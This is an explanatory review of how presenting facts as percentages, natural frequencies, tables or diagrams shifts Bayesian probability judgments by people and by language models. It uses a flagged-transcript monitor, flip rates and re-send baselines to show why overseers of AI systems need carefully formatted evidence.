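# How information format shapes probability judgments by language models and the people who oversee them

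## Formats, probability judgments and how an effect of format is measured

An information format is the way a given set of facts is presented, such as percentages, counts, words, a table or a chart. A probability judgment is an estimate of how likely something is, or a choice that depends on such an estimate. Psychologists have known for decades that people's probability judgments can shift when the same facts are presented in a different format. More recently, researchers have found similar shifts in large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

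Both findings matter for AI oversight. An overseer is a person who reads evidence about an AI system in order to approve, correct, restrict or stop it. That evidence is largely test results, error rates and the confidence a model states in its own answers. Somebody chose the form of each of those numbers, and often another model produced them.

### The flagged transcript

Suppose a company runs an automatic monitor over 10,000 transcripts of an AI system's work. One percent of the transcripts are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. An overseer opens a flagged transcript, knowing nothing else about it. How likely is it to be harmful?

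It is tempting to answer 90%. But 90% is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags, and the overseer needs the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful. Bayes' rule gets from one to the other. Write $H$ for "harmful" and $F$ for "flagged":

$$P(H\mid F)=\frac{P(H)\,P(F\mid H)}{P(H)\,P(F\mid H)+P(\text{not }H)\,P(F\mid \text{not }H)}$$

$P(H)$ is the base rate, which is how common harm is before any evidence about the particular transcript. $P(F\mid H)$ is the hit rate and $P(F\mid \text{not }H)$ the false-positive rate. The result, $P(H\mid F)$, is the posterior probability: the probability of harm once the flag has been combined with the base rate. With the percentages filled in:

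$$\frac{0.01\times 0.90}{0.01\times 0.90+0.99\times 0.10}=\frac{0.009}{0.108}\approx 8.33\%$$

The same problem can be stated in counts. Of the 10,000 transcripts, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 990 of those. So 90 of the 1,080 flagged transcripts are harmful, which is again 8.33%.

With percentages, the reader has to subtract the base rate from one, multiply each flagging rate by the size of its group, add the products and divide, all in decimals. With counts, the reader needs only one addition and one division, in whole numbers, because tallying the transcripts replaces the subtraction and multiplications. If the total of 1,080 is given, only the division remains. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) showed this in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* for a breast-cancer screening problem with the same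 structure. They also pointed out that a reader of counts can ignore the base rate, since the sizes of the two flagged groups already reflect it.

This works only for natural frequencies, which are counts that keep the base rate visible. Suppose a developer tests the monitor on 100 harmful and 100 harmless transcripts, and it flags 90 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. Of the 100 flagged transcripts, 90 are harmful. These counts don't reflect the base rate in real traffic, so anyone who applies the 90% there will be wrong by more than 80 percentage points. Writing "1% of transcripts are harmful" instead of "the probability of harm is 1%" doesn't help either. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed that percentages of a group need the same arithmetic as probabilities for a single case.

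Problems stated in percentages can sometimes be simplified too. When an event is rare, the hit rate is high and false alarms far outnumber hits, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage give a shortcut, which is to divide the base rate by the false-positive rate. Here that yields 10%, less than two percentage points from the correct answer. Most people do not find this shortcut. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites estimates of about 4% correct answers with probabilities and about 24% with natural frequencies.

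### Same information, different work

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in either one from the other. The representations are also computationally equivalent if anything that is quick and easy to infer from one is just as quick and easy to infer from the other. The two versions of the transcript problem are informationally but not computationally equivalent. The same is true of a table of coordinates and a graph of the same points. Both contain the peak of the curve, but a person sees it at once on the graph.

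How "quickly and easily" a format can be used depends on the reader's skills. Larkin and Simon give the example of Serbian and Croatian, which are nearly the same spoken language but are written in different alphabets, so readers of one struggle with the other's newspapers. A result about people therefore does not carry over to language models. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models problems that included the exact numbers from the transcript example, both as probabilities and as counts out of 10,000. The models came close to the right answers when asked for a single figure, so using counts could improve those answers only a little.

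Informational equivalence can also fail without anyone noticing. Readers can calculate 8.33% from "90 of 1,080", but they can't recover the counts from the percentage alone. The same percentage could also come from 9 of 108, for which the plausible range for the true rate is about 4% to 15%, compared with about 7% to 10% for the larger sample. An experiment that compares a count with a bare percentage may therefore be testing the effect of knowing the sample size along with the effect of format.

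### Three places where format enters

Format can vary in the input a model receives. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) wrote each row of data, such as a blood donor's record, as a bare list of values, sentences, a small table and several other layouts. They asked for the same classification every time.

Format also includes how the model must answer. It may have to pick an option, state one percentage or list several estimates. In an illustration from the multi-estimate study, Jhang asked gpt-6.1-sol how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The model's single answer was 2%. When it had to give five weighted estimates, they ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The gap is tiny and one item proves nothing, but the example illustrates how a model's stated probability depends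 partly on the form of answer requested.

Format can also vary on the overseer's screen, which could show the monitor's result as 8.33%, as "90 of 1,080", as the word "unlikely" or as a short bar. The monitor's result is the same in every case, so the format can change only the overseer's judgment.

An experiment that changes two features of format at once cannot separate their effects. For example, in their count versions, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage turned the facts into counts and also replaced the blank for a percentage with one for "how many out of how many". Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested every combination of two factors, so the effect of each can be estimated separately. The model was given a new sentence either as something it had learned or as something someone had said, and it answered with either one estimate or five weighted ones.

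### Error and calibration

The transcript problem has a correct answer, so the error of a judgment is simply its distance from 8.33%. An answer of 10% is off by 1.67 percentage points and an answer of 90% by 81.67. Over $n$ problems with judgments $\hat{y}_i$ and correct values $p_i$, the mean absolute error is

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat{y}_i-p_i\right|$$

Many questions have no such value. The sentence pairs in *Hearsay or Fact?* are labeled only for whether the new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. Jhang could therefore measure how much the models' judgments changed and whether they changed in the right direction, but not whether they changed by the right amount.

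When the correct probability is unknown but the outcomes are later observed, researchers measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model is well calibrated, events to which it assigns an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. A common summary, the expected calibration error, sorts the judgments into bands by stated probability and averages the gaps between each band's average stated probability and its observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases in each band. Good calibration is not enough to make a judgment useful. A monitor that gave every one of the 10,000 transcripts a 1% probability of harm would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find the 100 harmful ones.

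### Flip rate and the re-send baseline

To see whether a particular answer depends on the format, researchers present the same content in two formats and measure the flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes. Error and calibration don't show this.

The flip rate is a crude measure. Zhang and colleagues count an unusable output as a flip, which is reasonable for someone who needs an answer but can mislead. When they replaced the names of the answer options with synonyms in a task of checking claims against tables, the flip rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reached 47.6%. However, 43.7% of its outputs were unusable, so at most about 4% switched to the other valid answer. The flip rate also misses any shift that stays on one side of the decision boundary. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) describe a model whose probability for "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The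 change does not count as a flip because the answer is still "yes".

A bigger difficulty is that a model can give different outputs for the same prompt. Most systems pick each next word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always take the most probable word, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b, counting any difference in the text. Verdicts are steadier. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a model acting as a judge at temperature zero matched its own earlier outcome labels 96.7% of the time in one repeat and 93.3% in another. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quoted by Willison (2025), attributes the variation mainly to changes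 in server load. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on the load, and batch size affects rounding in the arithmetic, which can change the model's choice between words with nearly equal probabilities.

So a flip rate means little without a re-send baseline, the flip rate when an identical request goes out twice. The row-classification results of Zhang and colleagues show why. They listed the answer options in reverse order and compared the flips with those from a plain repeat:

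| Model | Identical request re-sent | Options reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.1% | 13.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.0% | 22.7% |

GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B change their answers at almost the same rate when the order of the options is reversed. Option order explains nearly all of Qwen's changes, but GPT-6 Luna ran at temperature 1, and its rate is hardly distinguishable from noise. GPT-6 Luna Decisions is a version that returns a probability for each option instead of text. It gives the same answer every time a question is repeated but is the most sensitive of the three to option order, so consistency across repeated runs is not evidence of consistency across formats.

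Format can affect a model's answers even when the flip rate is at the baseline. Suppose a model calls a transcript harmful with probability $p$ in one format and $q$ in another, with independent draws. The chance that the two answers differ is $p(1-q)+(1-p)q$. If $p$ is one half, this chance is one half for any $q$, so the flip rate would be the same even if the model answered "harmful" every time in the new format. For a noisy model, it is better to send each version many times and compare how often the model answers "harmful" in each format.

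If a rewrite flips more answers than re-sending the original prompt does, something in the rewrite mattered, but not necessarily the change the experimenter meant to test. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, 14.9% of the answers flipped. A harmless paraphrase of one sentence flipped 14.1%. In their tests on clinical triage questions, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the noise of repeated sampling, but 12 of those 14 did not hold up when compared with a paraphrase. Longer edits also caused more flips. On one triage question, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text changed by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%. An experimenter who wants to show that the switch from percentages to counts changed a model's answer, rather than rewording in general, therefore needs a control that rewords about as much text but keeps the percentages.

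People's answers also vary from one occasion to the next, but people remember questions, so asking the same one again is a poor test. Experimenters usually assign each person to one format at random, then compare the difference between the groups with the spread of answers within each group.

### A changed judgment and a worse one

The share of answers that change with the format doesn't establish whether the format does harm. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the options, Llama-3.3-70B changed 26.8% of its row classifications and its score rose from 44.0 to 51.4 on a 100-point scale. When they renamed the options A, B and so on, Qwen3.8-27B changed 25.5% of its classifications and its score fell from 52.2 to 47.9. Often the score barely moves. If a rewrite turns 100 right decisions wrong and 100 wrong ones right, accuracy stays the same, and an overseer who watches only accuracy will not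 learn that 200 decisions changed.

Changing an answer when the format changes can be an improvement. A person who answers 90% to the transcript problem in percentages and 8% in counts has been swayed by format, but the second answer is much more accurate. Someone who answers 90% both times has a flip rate of zero and an error of almost 82 points. Zhang and colleagues found many such consistent errors among the models that return probabilities. On row classification and anomaly detection, between 17% and 23% of decisions were wrong and stayed the same under every rewrite of the table.

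## Percentages and natural frequencies in human judgment

People do badly on problems like the one about the flagged transcript when the facts are given as percentages, and clearly better when they are given as natural frequencies. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet, 2015) reports that in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 experiments, the share of correct answers was 16% with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. Later experiments mostly found lower scores. The averages given earlier, about 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, come from a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017). *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (Cui, Lo and Liu, 2023) reports that the meta-analysis covered 226 results from 35 articles.

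Professionals show the effect too. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, describe an experiment in which 48 experienced physicians judged how likely colon cancer was after a positive screening test. The cancer affected 0.3% of people, and the test detected half of the cancers and gave a false alarm for 3% of people without cancer, so the right answer was about 5%. Only one of the 24 physicians who read percentages came close, with the group's answers ranging from 1% to 99%, while 16 of the 24 who read counts got it right.

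In a study by Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet, natural frequencies raised accuracy less among executives than among students. The researchers gave 259 management students and 181 executives two business problems each. In one problem, a factory buys 30% of its material from supplier A and the rest from supplier B. Of A's material, 15% is defective, and of B's, 10%. The task is to find the probability that a defective item came from A. In natural frequencies, A supplies 300 of every 1,000 items, of which 45 are defective, and B supplies 700, of which 70 are defective, so the answer is 45 of 115, or 39%. Over all four problems in the study, 19.7% of answers were correct with percentages and 38.8% with natural frequencies. Students accounted for most of that difference, with 14.6% correct for percentages and 40.5% for natural frequencies. For executives, the figures were 26.6% and 36.2%, a difference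 that could be due to chance (p = 0.095).

In the same data, counts did not bring wrong answers any closer to the correct one. The average error among wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points with percentages and 26.3 with counts. The mean absolute error across all answers fell from 19.2 points to 15.1 only because more people were exactly right.

### Adapted minds or visible sets

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people reason better with natural frequencies than with percentages. The first is that the mind's methods of inference suit the way people learned how common things were for most of human history, which was by meeting them one at a time. A natural frequency is the tally that such encounters produce. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, who argue for this view, compare the mind to a calculator that works with Arabic numerals and fails with Roman ones. Cosmides and Tooby (1996)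 went further and proposed evolved mechanisms that take frequencies as input and produce frequencies as output. In support of this account, people update their estimates fairly well when they see cases one after another, a point that Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024) also stress in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*. People do much worse when they read a summary of the same cases.

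On the rival account, counts help because they make nested sets visible. The 45 defective items from supplier A are part of both A's 300 items and the 115 defective items. Readers can see both relations in the counts but not in the percentages, because 15% and 10% are shares of different wholes.

The accounts make different predictions. If minds are tuned to counts, then counts should beat other formats that show the same sets, and pictures should help most when they show separate, countable things. If the benefit comes from making the sets visible, any format that shows them should help, with or without counts. This second account also predicts that people with stronger analytic skills will do better in every format, because people still have to use the structure they see.

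Several experiments favor visible sets:

- Girotto and Gonzalez (2001) stated problems as "chances" for a single case, divided up the way natural frequencies are, and people did about as well as with counts.
- Evans, Handley and colleagues (2000), in *Frequency versus probability formats in statistical word problems*, found that frequencies generally helped only when the presentation made it easy to picture one set inside another.
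- In experiments that Fenwick and colleagues review, Sirota and co-workers kept the type of diagram fixed and made its symbols more or less lifelike. This made no detectable difference. In the second of the two experiments, the data were about 13 times as likely if realism had no effect as if it had one.
- The same group trained students with either "chance" or frequency wording. Between 64% and 74% of answers were correct afterward, and the data were five times as likely if the wording made no difference.

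The evidence is mixed. Cui and colleagues report that Brase, a supporter of the first account, found people more accurate with grids of countable icons than with overlapping circles, although both show nested sets. Numeracy predicts success in both formats, as the nested-sets account expects, but Brase attributes this to differences in how well people can turn a problem into counts themselves.

The accounts are also closer than the dispute suggests. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues argue that "nested sets" is a new name for a point already in the 1995 paper, that natural frequencies leave fewer steps to compute. The calculation would be shorter however the mind evolved. The experiments support this explanation well, but they give much less support to the further claim that evolution prepared people for counts in particular.

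### Why most people still fail

About three quarters of people get Bayesian reasoning problems wrong even when the numbers are given as natural frequencies. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) gave 180 university students, most of them training to teach mathematics, one problem in each format and asked them to write out their calculations, to see what they did with the counts. The natural frequency version asked for a "proportion", which a student could give as 5% or as 10 out of 200.

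In 49% of the problems stated in counts, the students turned the counts back into probabilities and worked with those. Only 18% of the problems stated in probabilities led students to make the opposite switch. The share of correct answers depended far more on the format of the calculation than on the format of the problem:

| Problem stated in | Student calculated with counts | Student calculated with probabilities |
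|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | 61% correct | 9% correct |
| Probabilities | 53% correct | 13% correct |

Weber and colleagues suggest that this is a case of the *Einstellung* effect, in which a well-practiced method keeps people from noticing an easier one. German schools teach probability mostly through formulas and percentages. The students may also have felt that counts were not proper mathematics. The study can't distinguish between these two explanations.

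The study also can't show that converting the counts caused the failures, because the students chose their own method and the better ones may have preferred counts. Some evidence suggests they didn't. The 42 students preparing to teach at academic high schools got 50% of the problems right, compared with 21% for everyone else, but used counts no more often (32% of the time, compared with 35%).

Conversion explains only some of the wrong answers, though. If every student who read counts had kept them and done as well as those who did, 39% of the answers would still have been wrong. The 49% conversion rate may also be unusually high. The usual count version ends with a blank for "___ out of ___", which nudges people toward counts, but this one had no such blank. The students also saw or drew tree diagrams, which they knew from school as a way to lay out probabilities.

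Another common mistake is to divide by the wrong total. Talboy and Schneider, whose work Fenwick and colleagues describe, found that nearly everyone who missed the right answer had used a number straight from the problem, such as the size of the whole sample. In the supplier problem, this could mean answering "45 of 300", the hit rate, instead of "45 of 115". In the managers study, this mistake was more common with counts, where 13% to 15% of answers were the hit rate, than with percentages, where 5% to 6% were. Counts did reduce a different error, which was to repeat the base rate. About 11% of answers did this when the problem was in percentages, compared with about 2% when it was in counts.

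Evans and colleagues found that people who had to answer with a frequency were more likely to repeat the base rate and ignore the evidence about the case than people who had to answer with a probability. So the format of the facts and the format of the answer can have opposite effects on this error.

### Relative frequencies, wording and other questions

Unlike natural frequencies, relative frequencies, such as percentages of a group, do not preserve the base rate. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage therefore predicted that relative frequencies would be no easier to reason with than probabilities.

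Kopp (2025), in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, reports a 1988 experiment in which each of 48 people judged 12 problems, half in probabilities and half in relative frequencies. In one problem, a witness of known reliability says that the taxi in a hit-and-run was blue, in a city where few taxis are blue. The correct answers averaged 38%, but people's answers averaged 60% with probabilities and 77% with relative frequencies, close to the witness's reliability. Relative frequencies also failed to correct the opposite error, giving new evidence too little weight. In a problem about three balls drawn from an urn, the correct answers averaged 88%, but people's answers averaged 36% with probabilities and 41% with relative frequencies. Kopp did not test natural frequencies, so these results do not show that frequency formats fail in general.

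In seven experiments with 4,909 adults, Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich found that natural frequencies beat single-event probabilities only when the text was clearer than the standard version. In one problem, about a screening test for Down syndrome, the standard text says that "12 of every 15 such women" will test positive and leaves the reader to work out which women. The improved text names the group each time. It also introduces the false positives with "In addition to those 12 women, 799 women", which hints that the two numbers need adding. The correct answer is that 12 of the 811 positive results, or about 1.5%, are true positives.

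This helps to explain why results with natural frequencies vary so much. Sirota and colleagues cite one study in which no midwife solved a problem about screening for Down syndrome, and another in which almost 90% of highly numerate students solved a short one about red and green apples. Those studies also differed in their participants and subject matter, so wording can't explain the whole difference. But in a study that Fenwick and colleagues review, Ottley and co-workers raised the share of correct answers from about 5% to over 40% by changing only the text. That gain is larger than the average gain from switching to natural frequencies.

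The advantage also depends on the question. All the problems so far ask for a conditional probability, such as the chance of disease given a positive test. A joint probability is the chance that two things are both true, such as having the disease and testing positive. Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024), in *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, asked 335 students for joint probabilities and found no general advantage for natural frequencies, and percentages did better in 2-by-2 tables. Two earlier studies they cite found the same, with 96% correct against 79% in one (with only 24 participants) and 78% against 52% in the other.

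A table of percentages already contains the joint probability, so the student only has to copy it. With a table of counts, the student has to find the right cell and the right total. This fits the simple explanation that a format helps when it reduces the work needed to answer the question, but it is hard to reconcile with a general affinity for counts. The comparison was less clear when the information was in plain text. Raw scores favored counts, but the statistical model, which allowed for differences between students, favored probabilities.

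### Trees, tables and icon grids

Diagrams also help, on average. Fenwick and colleagues report that in McDowell and Jacobs's meta-analysis, visual aids were associated with a rise in correct answers from 4% to 26% for probabilities and from 24% to 47% for natural frequencies. By those figures, adding a visual aid to percentages helps about as much as switching to natural frequencies. But the averages combine studies with different people and problems. Binder and co-workers (2015) varied both format and diagram in one experiment and found a much smaller benefit for percentages. Cui and colleagues report that tree diagrams and 2-by-2 tables in that experiment raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 6% with percentages and from 26% to 51% with natural frequencies.

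The structure of the diagrams suggests why. A tree splits the whole group into branches, for example by supplier and then by whether the item is defective. If the tree shows counts, the reader finds 45 and 70 at the ends of two branches and adds them. If it shows percentages, the reader must first multiply along each branch. A 2-by-2 table can save the reader the addition by showing the total of 115 in its margin, next to the 45.

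An icon grid draws one symbol for each person or item and colors the symbols by group. Böcherer-Linder and Eichler (2019) found that people did far better with icon grids than with a unit square, which shows the same groups as areas. Icon grids also helped children in a 2021 study by Gigerenzer and co-workers, where most fourth graders, and most children with a learning disability in arithmetic, solved at least half of the problems with them. Witt and Dhami (2022) found that people judged risk better when the icons for "sick and tested positive" were close to those for everyone else who tested positive.

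Some visual aids don't help. Cui and colleagues describe a study by Khan and co-workers in which only about 20% of people solved a breast-cancer screening problem, and visual aids did not significantly raise that share. Most participants said they had used the aids, but some found them confusing and went back to the text, and others didn't trust them. In another experiment, pictures seemed to hinder people with low spatial ability.

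When a diagram contains the answer, the choice between percentages and counts matters much less. Kunzelmann and co-workers gave advanced medical students "double trees", which split a group by disease and then regroup it by test result. Every number was filled in, so the students only had to find the right one. According to Fenwick and colleagues, they succeeded 73% of the time with probabilities and 80% with natural frequencies. So anyone who knows which posterior probability a reader needs would probably do better to print it than to leave the reader to calculate it from well-chosen counts.

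### Training and expertise

People can learn to solve these problems with either percentages or natural frequencies, but they seem to forget how to use Bayes' rule with percentages faster than they forget how to translate percentages into natural frequencies. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) taught one group to put percentages into Bayes' rule and another to translate them into natural frequencies, then tested both groups on problems stated in percentages. The formula group reached roughly 60% correct and fell to about 20% after five weeks. The translation group reached as much as 90% and stayed there. In Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage's classroom study of medical students, 47% of the translation group and 16% of the formula group gave correct solutions two months later.

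Motivation can close much of that gap. When Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer paid people in the formula group for correct answers, the group's accuracy stayed at about 70%, and some participants said they had gone back and practiced. Prior teaching also matters. Kim and co-workers trained South Korean medical students with either the formula or natural frequencies, and both groups reached about 86%. Students without earlier instruction gained more from natural frequencies, while those who already knew the formula often did as well or better with it.

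Counts also help with harder problems. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues gave 64 medical students tasks with several tests, several diseases or unclear test results. The students got 7% right with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies. Another 78 students first read two pages on how to solve a simple one-test problem, then tried two of the harder tasks. Those who had read about Bayes' rule got 18% and 22% right, while those who had learned to translate percentages into counts got 40% on both. The group that learned and worked with counts throughout got 73% and 81%. The approach is limited because the number of counts doubles with each added yes-or-no test. With two possible diagnoses and ten tests, the bottom row of a frequency tree would hold 2,048 counts.

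People can know a subject well and still struggle with its probabilities. The physicians who judged the colon cancer test knew about screening, but only one in 24 could use the percentages. Having heard of Bayes' rule doesn't seem to help much either. Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet asked 91 of their management students about the rule. Although 69% had heard of it, only 12% could write it down, and those who had heard of it did not score detectably better in either format than those who hadn't.

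## The same probability problems given to language models

Current language models solve the problems that most people get wrong, at least when they can write out the calculation. Older models did worse. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models how likely various events were, such as rain or cold on a random day in England. The chance of rain plus the chance of cold without rain should equal the chance of rain or cold. The models' answers broke rules like this one in much the same pattern as people's answers do. Larger models were more consistent, but none was fully consistent. The prompt had told them to reply with only a number, which matters because it kept them from writing out the calculation.

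Studies of base rates from the same period gave mixed results. Jhang cites 2024 work by Li and Rui, who found that models sometimes followed Bayes' rule and sometimes judged by how typical a case looked. Jhang also cites a 2026 comparison in which GPT-5's judgments broke a rule of probability 18.8% of the time, compared with 58.5% for people.

### Percentages and counts with room to calculate

For the multi-estimate study, Jhang wrote 24 new base-rate scenarios that avoid the wording of the classic problems, which models may have seen in training. Jhang used four in a pilot and 20 in the formal study. Each scenario asks for the probability that a randomly chosen positive case is a true one. The base rate was 1%, 10% or 30%, and the test either detected 90% of true cases with a 10% false-positive rate or detected 80% with a 5% false-positive rate. Jhang presented every version both in percentages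 and in natural frequencies out of 10,000, and gave them to six model configurations: gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low and a high reasoning setting.

To measure how much a model uses the base rate, Jhang converted probabilities to log-odds, $\text{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. On this scale Bayes' rule is a simple addition:

$$\text{logit}\,P(H\mid F)=\text{logit}\,P(H)+\ln\frac{P(F\mid H)}{P(F\mid \text{not }H)}$$

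The last term depends only on the quality of the test. If the base rate goes up by some amount in log-odds, the correct answer goes up by exactly the same amount. So a line fitted through a model's answers at the three base rates should have a slope of 1. A model that ignored the base rate would give the same answer every time and have a slope of 0. (Jhang moved any answer below 0.5% or above 99.5% to that limit first, because log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%.)

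Jhang also calculated the mean absolute error, because a model's answers can have a slope of 1 and still be wrong. With the 90% and 10% test, the answers should be 8.33%, 50% and 79.41%. A model that greatly underestimated the strength of the test would get all three wrong, but its answers could still rise by the right amount as the base rate increased.

When asked for a single figure, all six configurations did almost perfectly. With percentages, the slopes were between 1.000 and 1.002, and the average errors were between 0.002 and 0.022 percentage points. People in the managers study missed by 15 to 19 points on average. The models' small errors left natural frequencies almost no room to improve their answers, and the slopes for the two formats differed by about 0.001 at most. The answers were also stable when Jhang re-sent 48 of these questions to each configuration, with between 41 and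 48 unchanged.

Jhang had expected this result from the pilot, in which all 48 single-figure answers from every configuration were within one point of the correct value. The plan published before the main test ruled out formal hypothesis tests if accuracy was this close to the maximum, so the base-rate results are descriptive. They don't show whether natural frequencies would help a model that does poorly on these problems.

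The prompt made the task easier in one respect by asking for the probability "on the last line", which let the models calculate on the lines above it. That may be how Qwen3-8B, a small open model run with its separate reasoning mode off, got within 0.022 points.

### Answers without working

Jhang later wrote similar problems as short stories and told models that had no reasoning stage to output exactly one line. When the models gave a single estimate per problem, GPT-4o mini's average error was 10.94 points and Qwen3-8B's was 29.94. Qwen3-8B's error was more than a thousand times what it had been in the first experiment. These averages come from only four problems per model, but Qwen3-8B's average error was also large in a follow-up with eight stories, at 37.3 points when it answered with a single percentage.

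Comparing the two experiments can't isolate the effect of prose, because they differed in other ways. The first let models work through the problem before answering, and the second didn't. Qwen3-8B also ran on a local machine in the first and through an online service in the second. The stories may still have made the problems harder, since numbers are harder to find in prose than in a structured problem.

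Other results from the same study suggest that most of the error came from answering without working through the calculation. Jhang gave the eight stories to gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers, and its average error stayed below half a point in every answer format tested. In a later experiment on 12 Bayesian scenarios, four models, including Qwen3-8B, missed by an average of 5.05 points when they answered directly. When the prompt asked for a short calculation first, the average error fell to 0.76 points.

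When models answered without working through the problem, they sometimes repeated a number from it, as people do when they answer with the hit rate. Across four forms of answer, 14 of Qwen3-8B's 32 percentage answers to the stories fell within 0.75 percentage points of a percentage in the text. In another experiment with four models, Jhang stated the problem's numbers either as percentages or as counts. When the models answered on the usual scale of 0 to 100, they repeated a number from the problem in 40 of 128 responses to the percentage versions and 7 of 128 responses to the count versions.

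Part of this apparent benefit of counts is built in, because a count above 100 cannot be a percentage, which leaves a model fewer numbers it can repeat. Repeating fewer numbers also doesn't make the answers right. When Jhang changed the answer scale, repetition fell sharply, but the errors grew.

### Asking a model to use natural frequencies

A model can also translate percentages into counts itself, as Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer trained people to do. Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, used a puzzle for schoolchildren to test whether reasoning models do this. A girl has hidden a card in one of three books. The card is next to the cat 90% of the time. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it isn't. The cat says that the card is not next to it.

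Araya's preferred solution uses 100 plastic blocks, one for each time the girl hides the card. Ninety go next to the cat and ten go farther away. The child then paints a block red for each time the cat says "not next to me". That makes 18 red blocks near the cat, where the statement is a lie, and 9 farther away, where it is true. The card is therefore next to the cat in 18 of the 27 red cases, so the cat is probably lying. Rewriting 20% as "20 out of 100" would not be enough, because the 18 and the 9 have to come from the same 100 blocks.

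Araya gave the models the puzzle in four stages. The first prompt suggested no method, the second asked for natural frequencies by name, the third added blocks, and the fourth added paint. The models did not explain the problem with natural frequencies unless the prompt asked for them. Even then, they used them inconsistently and kept returning to symbols and formulas.

This resembles what the students in Weber and colleagues' study did when they turned counts back into probabilities. The likeness may be superficial, because the habit was associated with wrong answers among the students, while a model that can carry out the formula loses little by using it. Araya was concerned with teaching, where an explanation in formulas is a drawback even if the answer is correct. An overseer who asks a model to explain a posterior probability has a similar reason to want counts, and may have to check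 that the explanation uses them properly.

### Single outcomes and summarized counts

A count such as "70 heads and 30 tails" summarizes a list of 100 tosses. It leaves out only their order, which doesn't matter if the tosses are independent. In *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*, Zaroukian gave GPT-4o mini either the list or the count in November 2024 and asked it to predict the next toss or the next ten. A parallel version used black and white balls drawn from a bag.

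The best strategy is to always predict the more common outcome, which would be right about 70% of the time. People often predict it only about as often as it occurs, which is called probability matching and would be right 58% of the time. For a single prediction, GPT-4o mini almost always chose the more common outcome. Over ten predictions, it chose that outcome 81% of the time for coins and 84% for balls, between probability matching and the best strategy.

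Whether the model was shown counts or single outcomes made no significant difference overall, but the effect of format differed significantly between coins and balls. That interaction is hard to interpret because the 160 sets of ten predictions came from only eight prompts, each sent 20 times, so a quirk in one list of outcomes could have produced it.

When GPT-4o mini was given the single outcomes, its comments usually began with a summary, which was usually wrong. In one case it counted 62 black and 48 white balls, a total of 110 from 100 draws. It often made a sensible prediction anyway, because predicting the more common color requires only a rough idea of which color is ahead.

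### Equal estimates that update differently

Two formats can lead a model to the same estimate and still leave it in a different position when new evidence arrives. Consider a coin that has come up heads in 6 of 8 tosses and another that has done so in 48 of 64. If all rates of heads were equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses is

$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

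which gives 70% for the first coin and 74% for the other. Now each coin is tossed 16 more times and lands heads 4 times. The correct probability drops to 42% for the coin with the short history, but only to 65% for the coin with the long one.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this to test whether the format of past evidence changes how much a model relies on it. The test has four steps:

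1. The model reads about 64 tosses, either as a sequence of heads and tails or as the two totals.
2. It estimates the probability of heads on the next toss. The researchers keep cases in which the sequence and the totals lead to estimates within two percentage points of each other.
3. They add the same 16 new tosses to both versions. In one variant 25% are heads, and in another 75% are.
4. They ask again and measure how far apart the estimates for the two variants are.

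A correct reasoner's estimates for the two variants should end up about 10 points apart, whichever format the first 64 tosses came in. Of six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, only Qwen3-32B behaved this way. In four models, the new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far when the first 64 were given as totals as when they were given as a sequence. In Qwen3.8-27B, the new tosses moved the estimate 2.5 times as far after a sequence as after totals.

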